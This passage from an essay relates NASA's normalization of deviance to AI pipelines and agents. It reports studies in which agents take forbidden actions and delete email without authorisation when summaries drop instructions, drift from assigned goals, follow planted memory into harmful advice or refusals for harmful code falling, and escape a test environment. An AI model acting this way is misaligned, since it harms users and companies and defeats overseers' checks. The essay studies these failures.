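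The reviewing call was right in all 1,296 episodes that Sun and colleagues analysed. When the handoff carried the complete finding, the third call never chose a forbidden action. When the finding went through several summaries, 97 percent of handoffs weakened or lost it, and the third call chose the forbidden action in 32 percent of cases. When the handoff left the approval for someone to sort out later, it weakened the finding less often, in 77 percent of cases, but forbidden actions rose to 61 percent. In one example, the handoff still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality that should not delay the work.

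These are not natural failure rates. Sun and colleagues designed the conditions to weaken the finding, produced each multi-step chain within a single response instead of in separate calls, and told the third call not to let caveats alone stop it from acting. The experiment is still useful because it separates two questions that the survival calculation combines: whether a caveat is passed on, and whether the next call can tell what it forbids. Passing on the caveat is not enough without the second.

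Light summarising weakened 25 percent of the findings but caused no forbidden actions, so anyone judging the pipeline by its outcomes would have thought its handoffs were sound.

### Calls that hold one fragment

At NASA, the people who had seen the damage often had different information from the people who could stop a launch. Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" tasks, in which a group must choose between options and each member has some facts that the others lack. The shared facts favour a wrong answer, and only the combined facts point to the right one. A 2012 meta-analysis of such studies, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that human groups talked much more about the facts they had in common and did worse than groups whose members had all the facts.

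*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turned the method into a test of 65 tasks for AI models. In one task, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. All four are told that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look like the worst option. Three of the agents are also each told something the others are not. One is told that a dam is about to release water into the river, which rules out a bridge, another that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the third that a massive fire is blocking the truck. North Hill is the right answer, but the agents can't tell without pooling these facts.

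Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30 percent of the time after discussion. A single agent with all the facts was right 81 percent of the time. Li and colleagues also ran three of the tasks with people:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | One member with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 13% | 39% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 1% | 23% | 73% |

Both groups improved by about the same amount but still did far worse than their members could have done with full information. The models had no careers, superiors or customer, so this part of structural secrecy does not seem to require any of these. Pressure to agree may also arise without people. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which mutual criticism led agents forecasting market outcomes to abandon a correct minority view.

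Discussion helped less in larger groups, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. Telling the agents to share everything raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 47 percent. Results varied widely by model, from no gain for GPT-5 Nano to 67 percent correct for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all of the models are older than today's best. Li and colleagues also let their agents ask each other questions, which a one-way pipeline does not allow. In the release example, the final call would have to rely on the information it received.

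Cemri and colleagues also looked for such failures in runs of multi-agent systems, and sorted them into 14 types in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), their collection has 1,642 records from seven frameworks, and the types fall into three groups: faults in a system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the groups' shares in an earlier set of just over 200 runs as 42, 37 and 21 percent, in that order. Cemri and colleagues reached a conclusion close to Vaughan's, that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed" (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026).

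Cemri and colleagues' scheme has a category for an agent that withholds information, which seems to be rare. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the scheme to runs of its own agents, puts it at 0.8 percent. Lost warnings could still be common, because someone reading a record will more easily notice an agent ignoring a request for a fact than a sentence missing from a summary that otherwise reads well. Most of the systems Cemri and colleagues studied also gave agents a shared workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that agents with private information fail in additional ways that the scheme has no category for.

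### A checker that reads only the report

Companies often add a model call that checks the output of the others. This call can compare a report with its instructions, look for contradictions and reject unsupported claims, but it can't notice a missing caveat if it receives only the report.

In the release example, suppose a checking call reads the final brief and recognises 90 percent of the serious caveats in it. If a given caveat reaches the brief 41 percent of the time, the checker catches it 37 percent of the time. A second checker that reads the same brief and makes independent mistakes raises this only to 41 percent, and more checkers cannot raise it higher. A single checker that reads the original logs would catch 90 percent. NASA's safety office at Marshall was in the position of the second checker because it depended on the booster engineers for its information.

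There is little direct evidence on this point. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes a single forecast in which later calls in a chain did not check whether the earlier evidence had any substance, and the chain then gave a confident probability. That is a slightly different fault, because the later calls could have noticed that the evidence was weak. The arithmetic above shows what must happen when a checker lacks the original evidence, but I know of no experiment that measures how often working pipelines are built that way.

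### Passing on the full record

If warnings are lost because summaries replace the full record, a pipeline's designer can pass the full record to later calls instead. NASA didn't have this option, because no senior manager could read every chart on every critical part. A program can copy a complete log into a later call with almost no effort, and some current models accept about a million tokens at once. Model calls also have no careers to protect, which removes one reason people keep quiet about problems.

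*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) compared a single agent with a chain of agents on 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. The single agent played eight lives of a game and kept its whole history. In the chain, eight agents played one life each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough to state the rules in full. All six models learned less in the chain, losing between 19 and 48 percent of what the single agent gained from experience.

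Liu then changed one thing at a time. These are the scores, out of five, for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where its chain lost most:

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| Each note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Each note based on the records of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| No notes; each agent receives all earlier records | 4.29 |
| One agent plays all eight lives | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did no harm as long as the new one received the records. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Letting the note-writer see the records helped, but rewording its instructions hardly did. The two strongest models carried a correct fact into the next note 87 to 89 percent of the time, so about 60 percent of such facts would survive four handoffs. They repeated a wrong statement about half the time and corrected it in only 16 to 20 percent of cases.

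Restoring missing information also helped in three other experiments. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round, GPT-4.1 went from 4 percent correct to 93 percent on 18 tasks. When Sun and colleagues put the full finding back into 64 damaged handoffs, forbidden actions fell from 85 percent to zero. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13 in 100 when the user repeated the lost instruction.

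The last result is the least complete, perhaps because the summary could do more damage than dropping one sentence. In one session, it turned a request to suggest deletions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam. A better remedy was to have a small model collect the user's standing instructions in a separate list and attach it to every summary. This method kept more than 90 percent of the instructions.

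The full record also has drawbacks. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that "context rot", the decline in a model's performance as its input grows, leads designers to shorten the text even before it reaches that limit. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proposes a way to compare the harm from added length with the harm from missing information. Suppose a step fails 10 percent of the time when it starts from a summary and 12 percent when it starts from the full record. If the extra length alone accounts for 6 of those 12 points, the step would fail only 6 percent of the time with the same information and no added length. The information missing from the summary therefore adds about 4 points to the failure rate, and the summary does better only because the full record's length adds 6.

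Saving a record also doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. Salle and colleagues tried saving the whole history to a file that the agent could consult after compaction. Task scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's scores fell on one set of tasks. The researchers did not report whether the file helped agents follow the rules.

Removing the handoff therefore removed most of the fault in the experiments of Liu, Li and Sun, but some errors remained. In Liu's games, even the agent with its whole history scored 0.4 to 2.7 points below one that received the rules. In the rebuilding tasks, the agents that cheated began before the first compaction, so a rule lost in compaction can't explain why they started. NASA also kept flying the shuttle after its managers saw Thiokol's full briefing on erosion in August 1985. The experiments also used tasks with known answers and mostly short records,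 conditions that favor passing everything on.

### Why a false all-clear is not a lie

Suppose the final call in the release example recommends release and adds that the payment service has no known problems. This is false, because earlier calls recorded three. But the pipeline could have produced the false statement without any call lying, since lying requires stating something one believes to be false so that someone else will believe it.

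The log-reading calls included the correct caveats in their output. The summarising calls, which were instructed to be brief, omitted the caveats but did not deny them. The merging call then received summaries that mentioned no problems and wrote that there were none. This was careless, because a report that mentions no problem doesn't show that anyone looked for one. But the merging call had received no caveats to conceal, and later calls repeated what they received. No single call had access to both the caveats and the all-clear. Jesse Moore was in much the same position after his July 1985 briefing, which the Presidential Commission later found had misled him without any intent to deceive. The people who designed the pipeline may still have been negligent.

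A model call can also introduce a false permission. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for permissions in agents' summaries that the record did not support. Two AI readers confirmed them in 0.1 percent of summaries from one open model and 1.3 percent from another. They read only summaries that a set of rules had flagged, so the true rates could be higher. At the 1.3 percent rate, a company with 100 handoffs a day would have at least one invented permission on about 73 percent of days, if the errors were independent. But invented restrictions were more common, appearing in 1.2 and 2.4 percent of the two models' summaries respectively, which is evidence against a general tendency to be too permissive.

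Engineers can investigate why a model call omitted a caveat more directly than the Commission could with Lawrence Mulloy. They can run the same call hundreds of times on the same log, changing only whether a caveat counts for or against release. If the call omits both kinds equally often, the loss is a normal result of shortening the log. If it mostly omits the unfavourable ones, the model or its instructions are biased, and the all-clear deserves less trust, though it may not be a lie. Showing that the model lied would take further evidence, such as reasoning in which it identifies a caveat as serious and then leaves it out so that the next call will approve the release.

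## Whether an AI pipeline can come to accept warning signs as normal

A pipeline can lose a warning in a single run, when a summary omits a caveat. Normalization of deviance takes many runs, because each decision has to build on earlier ones, as NASA's flight reviews did. It can happen in a pipeline only if something from one run carries over to the next.

### A pipeline without a past

Suppose the software company's release pipeline stores nothing, and nobody changes its model or instructions. Its recommendation on a given set of test logs then depends only on those logs and on chance. If it has a 5 percent chance of approving a particular dangerous release in January, it will have the same chance in December. Over 100 such releases it would almost certainly approve at least one, but its chance of approving each one would stay at 5 percent.

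The company might still see more bad releases get through because the releases had become worse. It might also see a change if its supplier replaced the model, but that update would create a different pipeline.

Stored state removes this protection. It can take several forms:

| Stored state | Starting point for the next run | How a departure could become the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Saved precedents | Earlier cases and the decisions on them | A case that resembles an approved one gets the same decision |
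| Memory notes | Rules or lessons that a model wrote after earlier runs | A note that slow payments are normal outlives the case behind it |
| Limits reset from past runs | A threshold calculated from values that passed | The highest value to pass becomes the basis of the next limit |
| Retraining on outputs that passed | Changed model weights | The model produces more of whatever the checks let through |

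A pipeline can also acquire precedents unintentionally. If its instructions are to compare each release with the one before, the previous release serves as a precedent even though the pipeline keeps no files of its own.

### A limit that moves

Resetting a limit from past runs is the easiest case to show with numbers. Suppose the company's payment service was designed for a backlog of up to 10,000 payments. It crashes at 25,000, but nobody knows that. The pipeline forecasts the peak backlog for each new release and approves the release if the forecast is no more than 20 percent above the largest backlog it has approved so far. For the first release, it uses the design limit as that largest backlog. Suppose also that the forecasts are accurate and that every release reaches the highest backlog the rule allows.

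| Release | Peak backlog | Above the largest approved so far | Above the design limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 20% | 20% | Approved, no crash |
| 2 | 14,400 | 20% | 44% | Approved, no crash |
| 3 | 17,300 | 20% | 73% | Approved, no crash |
| 4 | 20,700 | 20% | 107% | Approved, no crash |
| 5 | 24,900 | 20% | 149% | Approved, no crash |
| 6 | 29,900 | 20% | 199% | Approved, service crashes |

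A model that is given only the last maximum and the new forecast makes the same comparison six times. The fifth release comes within half a percent of the crash point and passes for the same reason as the first. A fixed backlog limit of 10,000 would have stopped the first release, when the backlog was still less than half of what the service could handle.

A smaller allowance only delays the crash. With 10 percent instead of 20, the service crashes at the tenth release, and with 5 percent at the nineteenth. Averaging doesn't prevent the crash either. If the rule allowed 20 percent above the average of the last five releases, all initially at 10,000, the service would crash at the fourteenth.

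The example is a worst case because every release goes right up to the limit. Erosion in the shuttle's field joints did not climb this way. Real backlogs would rise and fall, but under this rule the limit rises with each new record and never falls, so the protection would still weaken, only more slowly.

A few lines of ordinary code would follow the rule in the same way, so this kind of drift requires neither a belief nor a motive. A language model can also write a reason for accepting the backlog. After the fourth release, it could truthfully note that a backlog of 20,000 "caused no problems", and a later call could cite that note much as NASA's managers cited the experience base.

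Raising a limit isn't always a mistake. If the company doubled its servers, it would have a reason for a higher limit besides the last release not failing.

### Following an inherited history

An agent that works for hours builds up a history within a single run, because its earlier actions stay in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used this to study goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. Their agent managed a simulated stock portfolio. Its instructions gave it one goal, such as cutting the emissions of the companies it held, while news and emails pushed it towards another, such as profit. No stock served both goals.

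The drift score was the fall, under pressure, in the share of the budget that went to the right stocks. An agent that put 80 percent into them without pressure and 60 percent with pressure scored 0.2. In one version, the instructions told the agent to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after phases of up to 64 steps. The agents were worse at selling the old stocks than at refusing to buy more, so by default they kept investments that had been correct in the first phase.

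Arike and colleagues then tested two possible causes. When they replaced the first phase with one long message repeating a single token, drift was mostly low, so length alone probably did not cause the drift. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random text, drift rose. They suspect that agents copy the pattern of earlier replies, but they call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

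Newer models resist the pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with models from 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had these models continue, for ten steps, the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. This is a reasonable counterpart to Vaughan's observation that the same decisions kept recurring at NASA as the people changed.

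The result depends heavily on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where models were told to put insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over the transcript of a run under pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than trading stocks.

In another of their tests, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering mostly switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Writing the fixed design limit into every call's instructions is therefore a good safeguard only if the model gives the instructions more weight than the history in its context.

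None of this is quite normalization, because the agents had no warning sign to explain away and most of the pressure to drift came from outside messages. Agents that drifted did receive praise for their new strategy, though, which is a rough equivalent of a safe landing. Some newer models also identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it, whereas in Vaughan's account the people involved stop seeing the departure. GPT-4o mini came closer to that in the work of Arike and colleagues. When asked at the end of its hardest runs what its goal was, it usually named the wrong one.

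### One refund becomes a rule

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest match to Vaughan's sequence. The researchers simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and let it keep its past cases and the customers' ratings. After every ten rounds they tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had refunded a customer whose request was unreasonable and received a high rating. From then on, according to the researchers, it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings.

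This history has a departure from proper conduct, a good result, a stored record of both and a looser standard afterwards. But the standard loosened suddenly, while NASA took years to accept erosion. A safe flight was also weak evidence that the O-rings were safe, whereas the high rating was good evidence of what customers like. The rating was the wrong measure of whether the company should pay, so the refunds were closer to a badly chosen target than to a run of luck. This is also one simulated history, measured with ten requests at a time, so the exact round matters little.

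Shao and colleagues tested the effect more widely with 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They wrote the past cases themselves, put them in the memory of seven leading models and gave each model a new request. In one case the memory favoured reassurance, and the medical agent advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. On average the models acted against the interests of the user or the company about 72 percent of the time with the memory, and never without it.

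The researchers wrote the bad precedents, so these cases show that models will follow them, not that agents would build them up unaided. The rate was zero without memory, which also marks a difference from NASA. Deleting the file restored the model's original judgment at once, and nobody could have done that for an engineer who had spent four years clearing eroded O-rings for flight. Instructing the model to treat memories as references and decide independently was a milder remedy and only lowered the rate to 51 percent.

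Shao and colleagues' most striking result is harder to interpret. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of programming problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it had learned. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code then fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The model's weights had not changed, so this was drift through stored state. It was not drift through precedent in Vaughan's sense, because the saved strategies came from ordinary programming and presumably not from harmful requests that had turned out well. Shao and colleagues compared the agent with and without its memory, so some of the drop in refusals may come from having a lot of text about coding in the context.

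### Errors that nobody accepted

Memory can also make a system worse without any standard moving. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that look up similar past cases and use them as examples. One agent answered questions about health records, one planned routes for a self-driving car and one identified attacks on a network. The researchers compared four policies for adding new cases to the memory. These are the percentages of tasks each agent got right:

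| Policy | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add every case | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add cases that an AI judge approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add cases that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents that stored every case did worse than agents that stored none, because they copied old mistakes whenever a new task resembled an old one. The AI judge let many wrong cases into memory. In the health records test it admitted about 1,780 cases, but the agent could have got at most about 750 tasks right, so more than half of the stored cases must have been wrong. Performance still improved in that test, presumably because the agent had more examples to use, but in the driving test the agent did worse with the judge's memory than with a fixed one.

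This is ordinary error rather than normalization, because nobody recognised a wrong answer as a problem and decided to accept it. But the same copying would carry an accepted risk forward just as easily. The policy that worked best compared each case with a correct answer from outside the memory, as a fixed limit would. A company deciding whether to release software rarely has such an answer until something breaks.

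The choice of what to store also affects performance. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) had agents write guidance from records of earlier tasks. Some agents discarded the guidance after use and others stored it for later tasks. On household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 55 percent of the time when it discarded the guidance and 27 percent when it kept it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model, the rates were 96 and 93 percent.

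Wang and colleagues suspect that a faulty rule shapes what the agent does, the record of those actions goes into memory, and the agent later derives the same faulty rule from the record. Deleting the original rule would not break this loop. Their evidence is weak. Rules derived from records made under doubtful rules were more often doubtful themselves, but the cause may be that some tasks are harder than others. Their advice to keep the records and work out the reason again each time is still sensible. NASA did nearly the opposite when its later reviews kept little but the conclusion about erosion.

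### Retraining on what passed

Retraining changes the model itself, and here drift can be as gradual as it was at NASA. Shao and colleagues let small models train on coding tasks they had set themselves. The models' rate of safe responses to harmful requests, measured every ten steps, trended downwards over 200 steps. Another system, which used a computer on its own, lost its habit of avoiding phishing websites after self-training. Extra safety training afterwards only raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent.

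The training tasks contained nothing openly harmful. The models seem to have lost some of their caution as a side effect of unrelated practice; they had not learned from dangerous cases that ended well. This is a serious fault, but it involved no warning sign.

A company could come much closer to normalization by retraining a model on its own approved work. Suppose half of the model's release briefs contain a caveat, and the checking call passes 60 percent of those and 90 percent of the rest. If the company retrains the model on the briefs that passed, and the model learns to reproduce their mix, only 40 percent of the next round's briefs will contain a caveat, and about 12 percent will after five rounds. Every brief will have gone through the proper check. Unlike a memory file, the weights contain no separate entry for an engineer to find and delete.

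### Models that share mistakes

Vaughan thought that engineers accepted trade-offs partly because they had similar training. Many AI models also have similar training, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar their mistakes are. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, while guessing among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. Among 349 models answering mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

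Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A pair from Google and the company Writer agreed on over 99.8 percent of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some shared errors, since two correct models would both be marked wrong, but they can hardly explain the whole gap.

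This weakens the case for adding a second model to a pipeline as a checker. Suppose the checker is also wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong. If its wrong answers were spread randomly over three wrong options, it would repeat about 17 percent of the first model's errors. At the measured rate of agreement, it would repeat 30 percent. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own company, because they marked an answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake.

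Correlated errors differ from drift, since two models can share a blind spot from the start and never change. They could make drift harder to stop, because a checker with the same blind spots would be less likely to flag a problem with a precedent that the first model had stored. Kim and colleagues' experiments had no stored precedents, so they do not test this.

### Targets without careers

The pressures that make up Vaughan's culture of production have their nearest counterparts in the targets a company sets for a pipeline and the rewards that shaped its models. A model rewarded in training for finishing tasks may lean towards recommending release, but by themselves these targets and rewards produce a constant bias, not one that grows from run to run.

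The pipeline's memory can turn the bias into drift. Suppose the pipeline approves three in ten borderline releases and blocks the rest. Blocked releases never go into service, so they have no outcome. If the pipeline saves only cases with outcomes, then after ten borderline releases its memory will hold about three precedents, all in favour of release, even though it blocked most of the ten.

Shao and colleagues' test of automatic redesign is the best evidence that optimizing for a target can make a pipeline less safe without anyone asking for less safety. A program rearranged the steps of a coding pipeline over 20 rounds to find the version that did best on programming problems, using a score that did not include safety. The winning version made three attempts at each task and then used another model call to combine them. It refused 5.6 percent of requests for harmful code, compared with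 36.3 percent for the original, and the rate at which it produced harmful code rose from 54 to 83 percent. The combining call tended to prefer the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous one. The original pipeline was already far from safe.

Much of Vaughan's explanation of why people kept quiet has no clear counterpart in an AI pipeline. One engineer thought he lacked the rank to stop the launch. A pipeline has an order of authority too, because developers train models to put the operator's instructions above a user's. Menon and colleagues found that this deference mostly did not predict resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B usually followed the operator when operator and user instructions conflicted directly, yet it was among the models that drifted most.

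Fear has even less of a counterpart, since a model call that objects loses no job and doesn't remember the argument. Training can still produce something that looks like deference. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they presented the departure as a way to be helpful, and that blunt demands worked less well. Shared mistakes, rather than loyalty, explain most of a judge's preference for models from its own company. These differences don't rule out drift in a pipeline, since neither the moving limit nor the refunds depended on any of the three.

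### When the people drift

Most writing that applies Vaughan's phrase to AI is about the people who use the systems. In a late 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Embrace The Red), the security researcher Johann Rehberger defined the term as "the gradual and systemic over-reliance on LLM outputs". He considers large language models (LLMs) unreliable parts of any system. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a piece also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, connected the essay to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system will read, such as an email. He asked whether anyone would care about the weakness while no attack had caused headline-making economic harm.

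A company might let an agent read its email, see nothing bad happen for six months, and stop reviewing what the agent does, even though the software may not have changed. Months without an incident are weak evidence of safety for the same reason that the shuttle's earlier successful flights were, and here they may mean only that nobody has yet tried an attack.

Willison loosely describes Vaughan's idea as organisations getting away with ignoring safety protocols, but in Vaughan's account of Challenger, people mostly followed the protocols. Staff who skip a required review would fit Willison's description, while a company that formally drops the review after six months without incident, with a signed explanation, would be closer to Vaughan's account.

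*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the idea to the companies that build the models. Barkett, Graham and colleagues identify four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the weakening of independent oversight. They draw these from Challenger, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argue that all four operate in AI laboratories. They present no new data and acknowledge that three disasters cannot show how often normalization of deviance leads to disaster.

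Their strongest point is about oversight, since AI companies largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests. Their evidence for structural secrecy is weaker. They cite safety researchers who left and publicly complained that products came first. People who see a danger and say so have not normalized it, and their complaints fit a conflict over power or priorities at least as well. They also cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. The incident shows a failure of containment, but it would show normalization only if there were evidence that staff had already come to accept smaller escapes.

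To check whether the people or the pipeline has drifted, engineers can replay the first month's logs through the current system, with its current memory, and compare its recommendations with the original ones. If they match but the staff now approve them unread, the drift is in the staff. Each kind of drift can also reinforce the other. For example, a manager who has stopped reading the briefs clicks "approve" on a backlog of 14,400, the pipeline saves the click as a precedent, and the next brief states that a person reviewed a similar case and found it acceptable.
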